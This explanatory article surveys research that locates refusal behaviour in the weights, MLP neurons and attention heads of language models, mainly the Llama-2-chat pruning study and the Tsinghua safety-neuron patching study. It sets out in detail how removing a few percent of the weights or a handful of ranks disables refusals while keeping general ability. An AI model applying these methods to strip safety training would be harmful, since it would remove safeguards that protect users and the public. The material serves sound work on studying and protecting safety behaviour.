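# Locating Safety Behavior in the Neurons, Attention Heads and Weights of Language Models

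## What it means to locate safety behavior inside a language model

Safety localization is a branch of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It aims to find the internal parts of a chat model that make it refuse harmful requests. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, arranged in matrices. Since 2024 several groups have scored these weights, or larger units built from them, by how much they matter to refusal, and have then removed the highest-scoring ones to see whether the refusals stop, which they often do. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, traced refusal in Meta's Llama-2 chat models to about 3% of the weights. Removing those weights raised the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse from zero to over 90%, while most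 other abilities survived. It is harder to say whether such a result means that safety "is" in those weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four localization methods with ten sets of prompts and found that the located parts overlapped only partly from one set to the next.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest Llama-2. Each layer computes an attention output and an MLP output and adds both to the vector at each position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as a running sum:

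r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the vector after layer i, called the residual stream, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, and a later layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. Refusals tend to open with a few stock words, so in arithmetic terms a model refuses when the sum of all contributions produces higher logits for words like "Sorry" than for words like "Sure".

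The attention part of a layer contains multiple heads that work in parallel. Each head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector at every token position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the corresponding value vectors. An output matrix maps this average back into the residual stream. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so the word "counterfeit" early in a prompt can affect the first word of the answer only if some head carries that information forward.

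The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models, in which it has this form, with x for the vector it reads:

MLP(x) = W_down ( σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

The gate and up matrices each turn x into a longer list of numbers. The nonlinear function σ transforms each number in the gate matrix's list, and ⊙ then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The down matrix shortens the product to the size of the residual stream.

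It is easier to see what this does one entry at a time. Hidden unit i has a row g_i in the gate matrix and a row u_i in the up matrix, and its activation is the single number a_i = σ(g_i · x) × (u_i · x). The down matrix holds one vector d_i for the same unit. The whole formula then becomes a weighted sum:

MLP(x) = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n

The prompt changes a_i from token to token, but d_i is fixed after training. An MLP neuron can therefore move the residual stream only along the line of d_i, by an amount that depends on a_i and in the opposite direction if a_i is negative. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed this reading for an older MLP without the gate. In that reading, the incoming weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the outgoing vector is the value added when the pattern matches. Shone and Dunlap (2026) express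 the same idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, where they call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector".

### Three things called a neuron

Papers on safety localization use "neuron" for objects of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues use it to mean a single weight. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole row or column of a weight matrix, in the attention part as well as the MLP. Chen and colleagues mean the hidden unit with activation a_i and output vector d_i, which is the usual meaning elsewhere in interpretability. Other methods select whole layers instead of neurons, or weights in LoRA matrices (small add-on matrices that engineers train in place of the full model).

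The difference is large in practice. In the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token and each MLP has 11,008 hidden units. Each MLP neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, or 12,288 in all, and the model has about 350,000 such neurons. A region of 3% of the individual weights could include weights from every MLP neuron, while a region of 5% of the MLP neurons excludes the other 95% and all attention heads. So the small percentages these papers report are not comparable with one another, and a smaller one does not by itself mean a sharper localization. From here on, "weight" means one number, "MLP neuron" means the hidden unit, and rows and columns are called rows and columns.

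### How a model comes to refuse, and how researchers test it

After pretraining, a language model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on example conversations with good answers, which can include refusals. They then train it on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the second model and adjusts the chat model directly, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Chen and colleagues used DPO in their experiments because it is more stable and takes less compute.

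All of these stages change the model's weights, so whatever makes the trained model refuse must lie in those weights, in combination with what pretraining had already put there. But the training procedure doesn't require this mechanism to be compact or separate from the rest of the model.

Researchers measure refusal by sending a model harmful prompts and counting how many it refuses. Wei and colleagues used harmful instructions from AdvBench, 420 to locate the weights and 100 for testing. They searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that succeed. The name is slightly misleading, because a plain harmful request also counts as an attack. They measured ASR under ordinary use and in two hostile settings, one that added strings of characters optimized to break the refusal and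 one that altered how the output was sampled. Phrase-matching is a crude test, partly because it also counts gibberish from a damaged model as a successful attack.

Researchers also measure utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues averaged accuracy over six standard tests of reading and reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues used a general-knowledge exam, MMLU, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K. Without a utility test, a drop in refusals could simply mean that the whole model had been destroyed.

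### Score, select, remove, measure

Most of the studies use an identification dataset, a set of harmful prompts sometimes paired with refusals, to compute an importance score for every component. Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's loss, or a layer's output, would change if a given weight were set to zero. Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model's internal vector moves when a row or column of a weight matrix is set to zero. Chen and colleagues instead compared each MLP neuron's activation before and after safety training.

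Researchers then choose a cutoff and call the components that score above it the safety region, so their choice determines the region's size. A high score on harmful prompts may also reflect general competence, since a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the same weights on harmless prompts and excluded from the safety region any weight that also ranked high on those.

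They then remove the region, or copy activations into it, and measure ASR and utility again. Zhao and colleagues added a control that any such test needs. They zeroed an equal number of random rows and columns, which hardly affected refusal.

### A layer with three neurons

A toy MLP shows how removing and copying work. Let the residual stream have just two numbers. The first is the push toward refusal, and the model refuses when it exceeds 4. The second stands for everything that goes into fluent, competent text. Neuron A has the output vector (1, 0), neuron B has (1, 1) and neuron C has (0, 1). On a harmful prompt their activations are 3, 2 and 4, which gives

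3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) + 4 × (0, 1) = (5, 6)

and the model refuses. On a harmless prompt A is silent and the other two do not change, so the output is (2, 6) and the model answers.

| Prompt | Intervention | Activations of A, B, C | Output | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 3, 2, 4 | (5, 6) | Yes |
| Harmless | None | 0, 2, 4 | (2, 6) | No |
| Harmful | A set to zero | 0, 2, 4 | (2, 6) | No |
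| Harmful | B set to zero | 3, 0, 4 | (3, 4) | No |
| Harmful | B set to its mean | 3, 2, 4 | (5, 6) | Yes |
| Harmful | C set to zero | 3, 2, 0 | (5, 2) | Yes |
| Harmless | A copied from the harmful run | 3, 2, 4 | (5, 6) | Yes |

Ablation sets a component to zero or some other uninformative value. Zeroing A ends the refusal and leaves the second number unchanged, so A is necessary for refusal and specific to it. Zeroing neuron B also ends the refusal, but B has the same activation on both prompts, so it cannot distinguish them. Instead, it supplies a constant that the rest of the layer relies on. Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over many prompts. This leaves B's constant in place, so the model still refuses. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no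 special meaning for an activation. Zeroing can also put the network in a state that it never reaches in normal use.

The last row of the table shows activation patching, in which the experimenter saves an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Here, inserting A's activation from the harmful run makes the model refuse a harmless prompt, so A is sufficient for refusal. Patching from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether A is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if two neurons could each trigger the refusal alone, the model would still refuse after one was removed. Chen and colleagues patched between models, copying activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training.

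### From pruning to "knowledge neurons"

The scores that Wei and colleagues used, SNIP and Wanda, come from network pruning, where engineers score each weight by how much it matters and delete the lowest scorers to make the network smaller and reduce the compute it needs. Localization instead deletes the weights that score highest for one chosen behavior. In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues applied pruning to attention heads and found that removing many of them from trained models had little effect on performance. Wei and colleagues followed that work in scoring each example separately before averaging.

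Work on locating safety behavior also draws on research into factual recall. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues scored MLP neurons by how much they contributed to a model's completion of a factual statement, and called the high-scoring ones "knowledge neurons". Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely. The idea has held up in part. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to that fact.

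Much of the field had given up on neurons because a single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a new set of units from a model's activations. Recent results favor neurons more than most people expected. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step in a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Arora and colleagues traced subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B to only about 200 MLP neurons. The model's preference for the right verb form stayed almost as strong when they held every other MLP neuron at its mean, and nearly disappeared when they held those 200 at their means instead.

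A small set of neurons can account for a behavior, at least a narrow one such as subject-verb agreement. Agreement is easy to study because the experimenter compares two forms of one verb. A refusal can be worded in many ways and run for several sentences, and Chen and colleagues argue that methods built for fixed target tokens do not directly apply to it.

### What a true localization would be good for

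Researchers most often locate safety behavior in order to protect it. Companies and users often fine-tune a chat model for their own tasks, which can weaken its refusals even when the new training data look harmless. If refusal depended on a known set of weights, a developer could freeze those and train the rest. Locating safety behavior can also help with monitoring. Chen and colleagues fed the activations of their safety neurons to a simple classifier that predicts, before the model has written anything, whether the answer will be harmful. Shone and Dunlap tested individual MLP neurons as detectors of harmful text and found them generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. To repair a model's safety behavior, Zhao and colleagues trained only the rows and columns they had located, using 50 documents in which the model refuses harmful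 questions.

What a localization must get right depends on how it will be used. A detector only has to predict well, which it can do using neurons that correlate with refusal without causing it. Freezing requires much more, because it fails if the behavior also depends on weights outside the frozen set. Li and colleagues propose three requirements for a meaningful safety region. Changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests, ablating it should leave other abilities intact, and a method should find the same region when given different identification datasets, which they call convergent identifiability. By their account, most earlier work had checked the first two requirements to some extent, but the third remained unverified.

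## Scoring individual weights: the 2024 Princeton study of Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, looked for the smallest set of weights that contributes only to refusal. Deleting the weights that score highest on refusals wrecks the model, so they excluded whatever the model also needs for harmless prompts. They scored individual weights with two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda, and whole directions in a layer's output with a measure of their own.

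### SNIP: estimating the loss without a weight

Take a harmful prompt and a refusal that the model gave in reply. The loss on this pair is

L = −log p(refusal | prompt)

and it rises as the model becomes less likely to give that refusal. The direct way to score a weight would be to set it to zero, run the model again and see how far the loss moves. With nearly 7 billion weights in the smaller Llama-2, this would take nearly 7 billion runs for every prompt.

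SNIP estimates the answer instead. If all other weights stay fixed, a small change δ in a weight w changes the loss by about δ times the slope of the loss at that point:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + δ · ∂L/∂w

Setting the weight to zero means that δ = −w, so

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 gives an estimated rise in loss of 0.1, which makes the refusal about 10% less likely. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for all weights at once. Wei and colleagues drop the sign and average over the examples in the identification dataset:

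I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) introduced the score in *SNIP* to prune image classifiers before training. They imagined an on/off switch on every connection and measured how fast the loss changes as the switch starts to turn off, which gives the same product of weight and slope. They wanted to keep every connection that a network might need for learning, so they counted a connection as important if its effect was large in either direction.

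In a trained network, taking the absolute value before averaging matters. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), who derived a similar score in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, pointed out that training pushes the average slope toward zero. Suppose removing a weight would raise the loss by 0.1 on one example and lower it by 0.1 on another. Averaging the signed effects gives zero, which hides the weight's influence, while averaging their absolute values gives 0.1.

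Dropping the sign makes the score less useful for locating refusal, though, because a weight whose removal makes refusal less likely can get the same score as one whose removal makes refusal more likely. The estimate is also rough. As Molchanov and colleagues acknowledge in their derivation, it ignores any curvature in the loss between the weight's current value and zero, and it treats the weights as independent, so two weights that can substitute for each other can both score low.

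### Wanda: the size of a weight times the size of its input

Wanda needs no slopes. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, where they start from a unit with two inputs. Suppose its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.02 × 100. The first weight is 25 times larger, but the second contributes 2 to the output and the first only 0.5. Pruning by weight size alone would delete the wrong one. In large language models this happens in practice, because a few internal features are about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input it acts on:

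I(W_ij) = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens. Wei and colleagues included only the response tokens in this sum, since they wanted to know what matters for producing the refusal.

SNIP estimates a weight's effect on the probability of the refusal, whereas Wanda estimates its effect on one layer's output, whether or not that effect changes the refusal. Wanda also has a limited ability to distinguish two behaviors. A weight has the same value on harmful and harmless prompts, so its two scores can differ only if the norm of its input differs, and that difference is the same for all weights with the same input. Wei and colleagues found SNIP slightly better in early experiments and used it for their main results.

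With both scores, they ranked each weight only against the others in its row, which feed the same output. Sun and colleagues had found that this works better for pruning language models than ranking across a whole layer. But because every row of every matrix supplies the same percentage of top-scoring weights, the candidates are spread evenly over the model before any subtraction. If refusal depended mainly on a few layers, this ranking would not reveal it.

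### ActSVD: the main directions of a layer's output

A behavior might depend on a direction that many weights produce together, and then no single weight would stand out. Wei and colleagues devised ActSVD to look for such directions. It collects a layer's outputs over all response tokens into a matrix, WX, and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the output each accounts for. If a layer with two outputs produced (9, 1), (−8, 1) and (10, −1) over three tokens, the top direction would lie almost exactly along the first axis.

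Let U hold the top r directions as its columns. Then the matrix

Ŵ = U Uᵀ W

keeps only the part of the layer's output that lies along them. Wei and colleagues prove that no other matrix of rank r reproduces the layer's outputs on the chosen data more closely. They call each direction's share of the weight matrix a "rank". In the example, removing the top rank would come close to erasing the first row of W.

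A percentage of ranks is not comparable with a percentage of weights. Removing a single rank usually changes every weight in the matrix slightly. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 100 ranks are 2.4% of the 4,096 possible, but storing them takes about 820,000 numbers, which is 4.9% of the number of weights in the matrix.

### Subtracting what the model needs for everything else

For single weights, the subtraction is a set difference based on two rankings by SNIP score. Wei and colleagues took the top-scoring share of weights in each row for safety and excluded those also in the top share for utility. The example below applies this to a row of ten weights, where the top four on each score count as important.

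| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | Top four for safety | Top four for utility | In the safety region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | No | Yes | No |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | No | No | No |
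| 10 | 0 | 2 | No | No | No |

Each column of scores adds up to 50. Removing the top four safety weights would take away 34 points of safety and 26 of utility, so the model would lose both. After the subtraction only weights 2 and 4 remain, and removing them costs 16 points of safety and 7 of utility. (Adding up scores like this assumes that the weights act independently, as SNIP does.)

The result depends heavily on where the cutoffs fall. If the top five weights counted as important for utility, the region would lose weight 2 and shrink by half. Weight 5 is left out because it just misses the safety cutoff, even though it has no utility score. Removing weights 4 and 5 together would have lowered safety by 13 points and utility by only 1.

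A rule that ranks weights by the difference between their two scores would pick exactly those two. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a graded rule like this with set difference for a different behavior, obeying an instruction to lie, in five chat models. The two rules chose almost entirely different weights, with an IoU of at most 0.04. On average, editing either set made the models more honest, but the graded rule raised the rate of honest answers by 13.6 percentage points more. So a set difference can find weights that affect a behavior and still miss most of those that another reasonable rule would find.

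For ranks, the counterpart of set difference is an orthogonal projection. Let Πˢ be the matrix that keeps only the part of an output along the main safety directions, and Πᵘ the one that does this for utility. Wei and colleagues subtract

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

from the weight matrix, where I is the identity matrix. Read from right to left, the formula takes the layer's output, keeps the part along the safety directions, and discards whatever also lies along the utility directions. Suppose that a layer produces (3, 4) on a refusal, that the safety direction points the same way, and that the utility direction is the first axis. The safety part is then all of (3, 4), of which (0, 4) does not lie along the utility direction. The edited layer produces (3, 0).

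### Removing the regions from Llama-2-chat

Wei and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. To build the safety dataset, they gave the 7B model the 420 AdvBench prompts reserved for scoring and collected its refusals. They also made a version that kept only the opening judgment, such as "I am sorry", and could locate the region about as well with it as with the full refusals. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how a refusal begins. The harmless examples came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public set of instructions and answers, after a phrase filter removed anything related to safety. Each scoring run used a sample of 128 examples.

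They measured ASR on the other 100 AdvBench prompts in the three settings described earlier. Only the plain setting included a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In the sampling attack, the model answered each prompt five times, and the attack counted as a success if at least one answer contained no refusal phrase. The table shows some of their results.

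| Model | Removed | ASR, plain | ASR, added suffix | ASR, altered sampling | Accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | Up to 96 of 4,096 ranks | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
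| 13B | 2.15% of weights | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 13B | Up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Accuracy stayed above 0.5 with less than 3% of the weights removed. Without the subtraction, removing the top safety weights also ended the refusals, but the 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Removing only the top rank for safety lowered it to 0.38. Wei and colleagues explain that such a model can no longer write grammatical text, so it cannot write a refusal.

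A model's remaining utility is best judged against the accuracy it would get by guessing. Three of the six tasks offer two possible answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would average about 0.375. A model with an accuracy of 0.35 has therefore lost everything the tasks measure. The 7B model with a plain ASR of 0.92 has an accuracy of 0.51, which means it has lost about a third of its margin over guessing. That is more damage than the paper's phrase "mostly maintaining utility" suggests.

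The results with intact accuracy are the cleaner evidence for a separable safety region. Removing 0.86% of the weights left the 7B model's accuracy at 0.58 and brought ASR close to 1 in the hostile settings, yet the model still refused 94% of plain requests. The original 7B model was already somewhat vulnerable to the suffixes, unlike the 13B model. Removing ranks instead raised the 7B model's ASR on plain requests to about 0.7 with no measurable loss of accuracy, and an update of at most six ranks had much the same effect. On the 13B model, an ASR above 0.9 on plain requests again came with lower accuracy.

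A follow-up by Li and Kim (2024), *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, shows how much the system prompt can matter. They removed about 1.3% of the units in the 7B Llama-2-chat, taking out whole input channels and output units instead of single weights. ASR rose from 3% to 19% with a system prompt and from 18% to 84% without one, while average accuracy fell by little more than a point. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing 1.4% of the units raised ASR to 80% with a system prompt and 93% without, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. The basic finding thus holds for coarser units and a newer model, though the newer model lost somewhat more accuracy.

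Gibberish may also have inflated some of the ASR figures. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) saw this in one of their tests on pruned versions of newer models, reported in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, which shares two authors with the 2024 paper. They relied instead on a classifier that also checks whether the answer contains specific, relevant information. Gibberish is an unlikely explanation for the 2024 results with accuracy near 0.58. It could account for some of the apparent successes where accuracy was near 0.51, and probably a good deal more where it was near 0.35.

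### Attention heads that detect harmful prompts

Wei and colleagues also tried probing, a common way of finding where a model represents something. They ran 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions through the model and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of instruction apart and tested it on held-out instructions.

Over half of the heads had an accuracy above 0.95. The lowest accuracy was 0.78 in the 7B model and 0.74 in the 13B model, and heads in the middle layers tended to do best. Removing the highest-scoring heads, from 10 up to 300 of the 1,024 in the 7B model, raised ASR less than set difference did at the same accuracy on the six tasks.

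This would be expected if information about harm is present in many places and only some of them affect the answer. The probing task was also easy, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a general instruction set. The two sets differ in topic and wording, so a head that encodes only the topic could separate them. The comparison with set difference is also not quite even, because removing a head in the 7B model deletes all of its roughly 2 million weights, whereas set difference can pick out individual weights within a head. The experiment shows that high probing accuracy is a poor guide to which heads to remove, but it leaves open whether a causal score for heads would do better.

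### Less overlap in the MLP layers

The subtraction is needed because safety and utility rely partly on the same weights. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for each in every matrix of the 7B model. The region sizes they report imply that, across the whole model, just over half of the top safety weights are also top utility weights. This is an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.35, compared with 0.03 for two random selections of 5%.

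The overlap was lower in the MLP layers than in attention. A second comparison, using the 100 main output directions for each behavior, gave the same pattern. Here they used a similarity that equals 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 when they are perpendicular:

φ = ‖(Uᵘ)ᵀ Uˢ‖² / 100

Wei and colleagues concluded that MLP layers appear to encode more differentiated behaviors. Because the ranking takes an equal share of every row, the subtraction leaves more of the safety weights where the overlap is low, so the final region contains proportionally more MLP weights. Removing the MLP and attention parts of the region separately would be a more direct test, but they do not report one.

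### Removing the lowest-scoring weights

To test whether the weights with the lowest safety scores are useless or even harmful to refusal, Wei and colleagues deleted them and compared the result with deleting weights at random. Random deletion made the 7B model noticeably less safe and pushed its accuracy below 0.5 after only 10% of the weights were removed. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights left accuracy largely stable and slightly lowered ASR in both hostile settings. The 13B results were less consistent. Under altered sampling, deleting by SNIP score slightly lowered ASR over part of the range, while deleting by Wanda score raised it.

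SNIP ignores the sign of a weight's estimated effect, so a weight that strongly undermines refusal would rank near the top, and a score near zero means little estimated effect in either direction. This fits poorly with Wei and colleagues' suggestion that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety. The gain may have another cause. For instance, the researchers optimized the suffixes against unmodified models, and they note that these suffixes may not transfer to a modified one.

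### One model family and more than one possible region

Wei and colleagues' main stated limitation is that they tested only Llama-2-chat, because few openly available models at the time had strong safety training. They warn that models trained on other data or by other methods might behave differently. They also probed only attention heads, although their results suggest that the MLP layers would be a better place to look. The results also call for caution because they tried many combinations of cutoffs and reported the best, and they describe no separate set of prompts for choosing among them. With 100 test prompts, differences of a few points in ASR mean little.

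Freezing the top safety weights kept later fine-tuning from weakening the refusals only when the fine-tuning was very light. Wei and colleagues also did not compare regions found using different sets of prompts, as Li and colleagues later did.

Orgad and colleagues have since extended the approach to Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, and their results raise doubts about how to interpret the 3% figure. They kept the sign of the SNIP score. Removing the weights that it identified as supporting the text of refusals did not properly end refusal. They ended it by scoring harmful answers instead and removing the weights that appeared to suppress those answers. The original method removed about 2,600 times as many weights, had similar effects on behavior and did somewhat more damage to general abilities.

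In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% between the two sets of weights. If this is an IoU, roughly half of the small set lies inside the large one, because the large set is 2,600 times larger and the IoU therefore cannot exceed about 0.04%. If it is a share of the small set, the two are practically disjoint. Under either reading, a tiny fraction of the weights was enough to produce much the same loss of refusals. The size of the region found in 2024 therefore depends on how Wei and colleagues searched for it, and does not measure how much of the model is needed for refusal.

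## Copying activations from an aligned model: the Tsinghua study of safety neurons

Removing weights from a chat model can show that its refusals depend on them, but not that those weights would be enough to make an unsafe model refuse. To test whether a small set of neurons is enough, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University took models without safety training, copied in the activations of a few percent of the MLP neurons from each model's safety-trained version, and measured how much safer the answers became. They released the study in June 2024 with three models. The revised version, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and adds a fourth, Qwen2.5-3B.

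### Three versions of the same network

Chen and colleagues did the safety training themselves so that they could compare the same network before and after, whereas Wei and colleagues had used chat models as Meta released them. They took the pretrained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B and trained each in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 110,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The second was DPO on about 42,500 pairs of answers that people had compared for harmfulness. This gave them base, SFT and DPO versions of each model.

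For both stages they used (IA)³, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns multipliers for the activations. They applied it only to the MLP layers, so each stage produced about 350,000 multipliers in Llama-2-7B, one for each MLP neuron, or 0.005% of the number of weights in the model. A multiplier of 1.2 makes a neuron's activation a_i 20% larger and doesn't change its output vector d_i. Comparing a neuron between two models makes sense only if it has the same function in both. Ordinary fine-tuning would not guarantee this, because it can change a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

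They measured safety with a cost model, a separate language model trained to rate how harmful an answer is. Lower scores are safer, and any score above zero counted as harmful. For example, a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. On 200 prompts from BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, the DPO version of Llama-2 averaged −11.8, compared with about −14 for Meta's own chat model, so the training had worked reasonably well.

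A model can lower its average cost score by refusing more often or by giving milder answers, so the average, unlike an ASR, doesn't show how many harmful answers remain. As a check, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the same Llama-2 answers for harmlessness. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.77 with the cost scores, which is good but leaves room for disagreement about individual answers.

### Generation-time activation contrasting

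Chen and colleagues scored neurons by how much their activations differed between the SFT and DPO versions. They called this generation-time activation contrasting, and later inference-time activation contrasting. The SFT model first answers 200 prompts. Both models then process the same prompts followed by the SFT model's answers, and the researchers record every MLP neuron's activation at each position from which the model predicts a token of the answer. This gives about 40,000 pairs of activations per neuron. The change score is the root mean square of the differences:

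S_i = √( average of (a_i in DPO − a_i in SFT)² )

Both models have to process the same text, because otherwise a neuron's activations could differ just because the words did. But the DPO model might never have written that text, so Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on the DPO model's own answers and found neurons that worked about equally well.

Squaring the differences gives extra weight to large, rare changes. If a neuron's activation changes by 0.1 on each of 100 tokens, its score is 0.1. A neuron that changes by 1 on only one of the 100 tokens also scores 0.1, although its average change is a tenth as large. The extra weight is useful if the decisive change happens at one word, such as the first word of a refusal.

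The score ignores a neuron's output vector d_i, so a neuron with a long output vector can rank below one with a short vector even if it changes the residual stream more. The score also can't distinguish a neuron that causes safer answers from one that only reacts to changes elsewhere in the network. Chen and colleagues therefore used high scores to choose candidate neurons, then tested them by patching.

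### Dynamic activation patching, token by token

In ordinary activation patching, the experimenter looks only at the prediction for the next token. That is too short for judging whether an answer is harmful, so Chen and colleagues repeated the patch for every token of the answer:

1. The DPO model processes the text so far, and the experimenter saves the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. The unaligned model processes the same text, with the saved values in place of its own for those neurons. It computes everything else itself.
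3. The unaligned model's prediction supplies the next token, which the experimenter adds to the text.
4. Both models process the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends.

The patched model writes the whole answer, but the DPO model processes each word as it is added, so its activations are always computed from the text so far. If the patched model begins to comply with a harmful request, the DPO model's activations at the next step reflect the partly written harmful answer, and copying them may make the rest of the answer safer.

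### How much of the safety gain the neurons restore

Chen and colleagues patched increasing numbers of neurons in order of their change scores. Safety improved gradually, and at about 20,000 neurons the SFT models were nearly as safe as their DPO versions. The researchers used this number for all three models. It amounts to 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The percentages differ only because the models have different numbers of neurons, so they don't show that safety is more concentrated in Gemma.

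The revised paper measures the result as a causal effect, the share of the safety gap that patching closes:

C = (patched score − starting score) / (DPO score − starting score)

In the paper's 2024 version, for example, the SFT model of Llama-2 had an average cost of 5.0 on the HarmBench prompts, and the DPO model had −11.0. Patching lowered the SFT model's cost to −8.0, which closed 13 points of the 16-point gap, or 81%. The revised figures in the table come from Papernotes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a third-party summary of the paper.

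| Model | Version patched | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 56% | 65% | 63% | 78% |
| Llama-2-7B | SFT | 101% | 101% | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 71% | 63% | 134% | 103% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 90% | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | SFT | 96% | 84% | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 83% | 81% | 68% | 83% |

The abstract of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports a recovery of over 90% across various benchmarks, but that figure describes the best cases. The 16 results for SFT models average 83%, and only three are above 90%. The cost scores from 2024 give similar recoveries, ranging from 67% to 104% with an average of 84%. The 134% for the base version of Mistral means that the patched model scored as safer than the DPO version on HarmBench. The gap between the base and DPO versions was also smaller on HarmBench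 than on the other test sets (5 points in the 2024 version of the paper, against 9 to 12), so each point of improvement adds more to the percentage.

Recovery of around 80% is still a lot for so few neurons, and it carries over to new prompts. Chen and colleagues had chosen the neurons with prompts from their DPO training data, while all four test sets came from elsewhere. JailbreakLLMs, for instance, contains jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Patching also preserved the models' general ability. In the 2024 version, it raised the SFT models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.1 on Wikipedia text.

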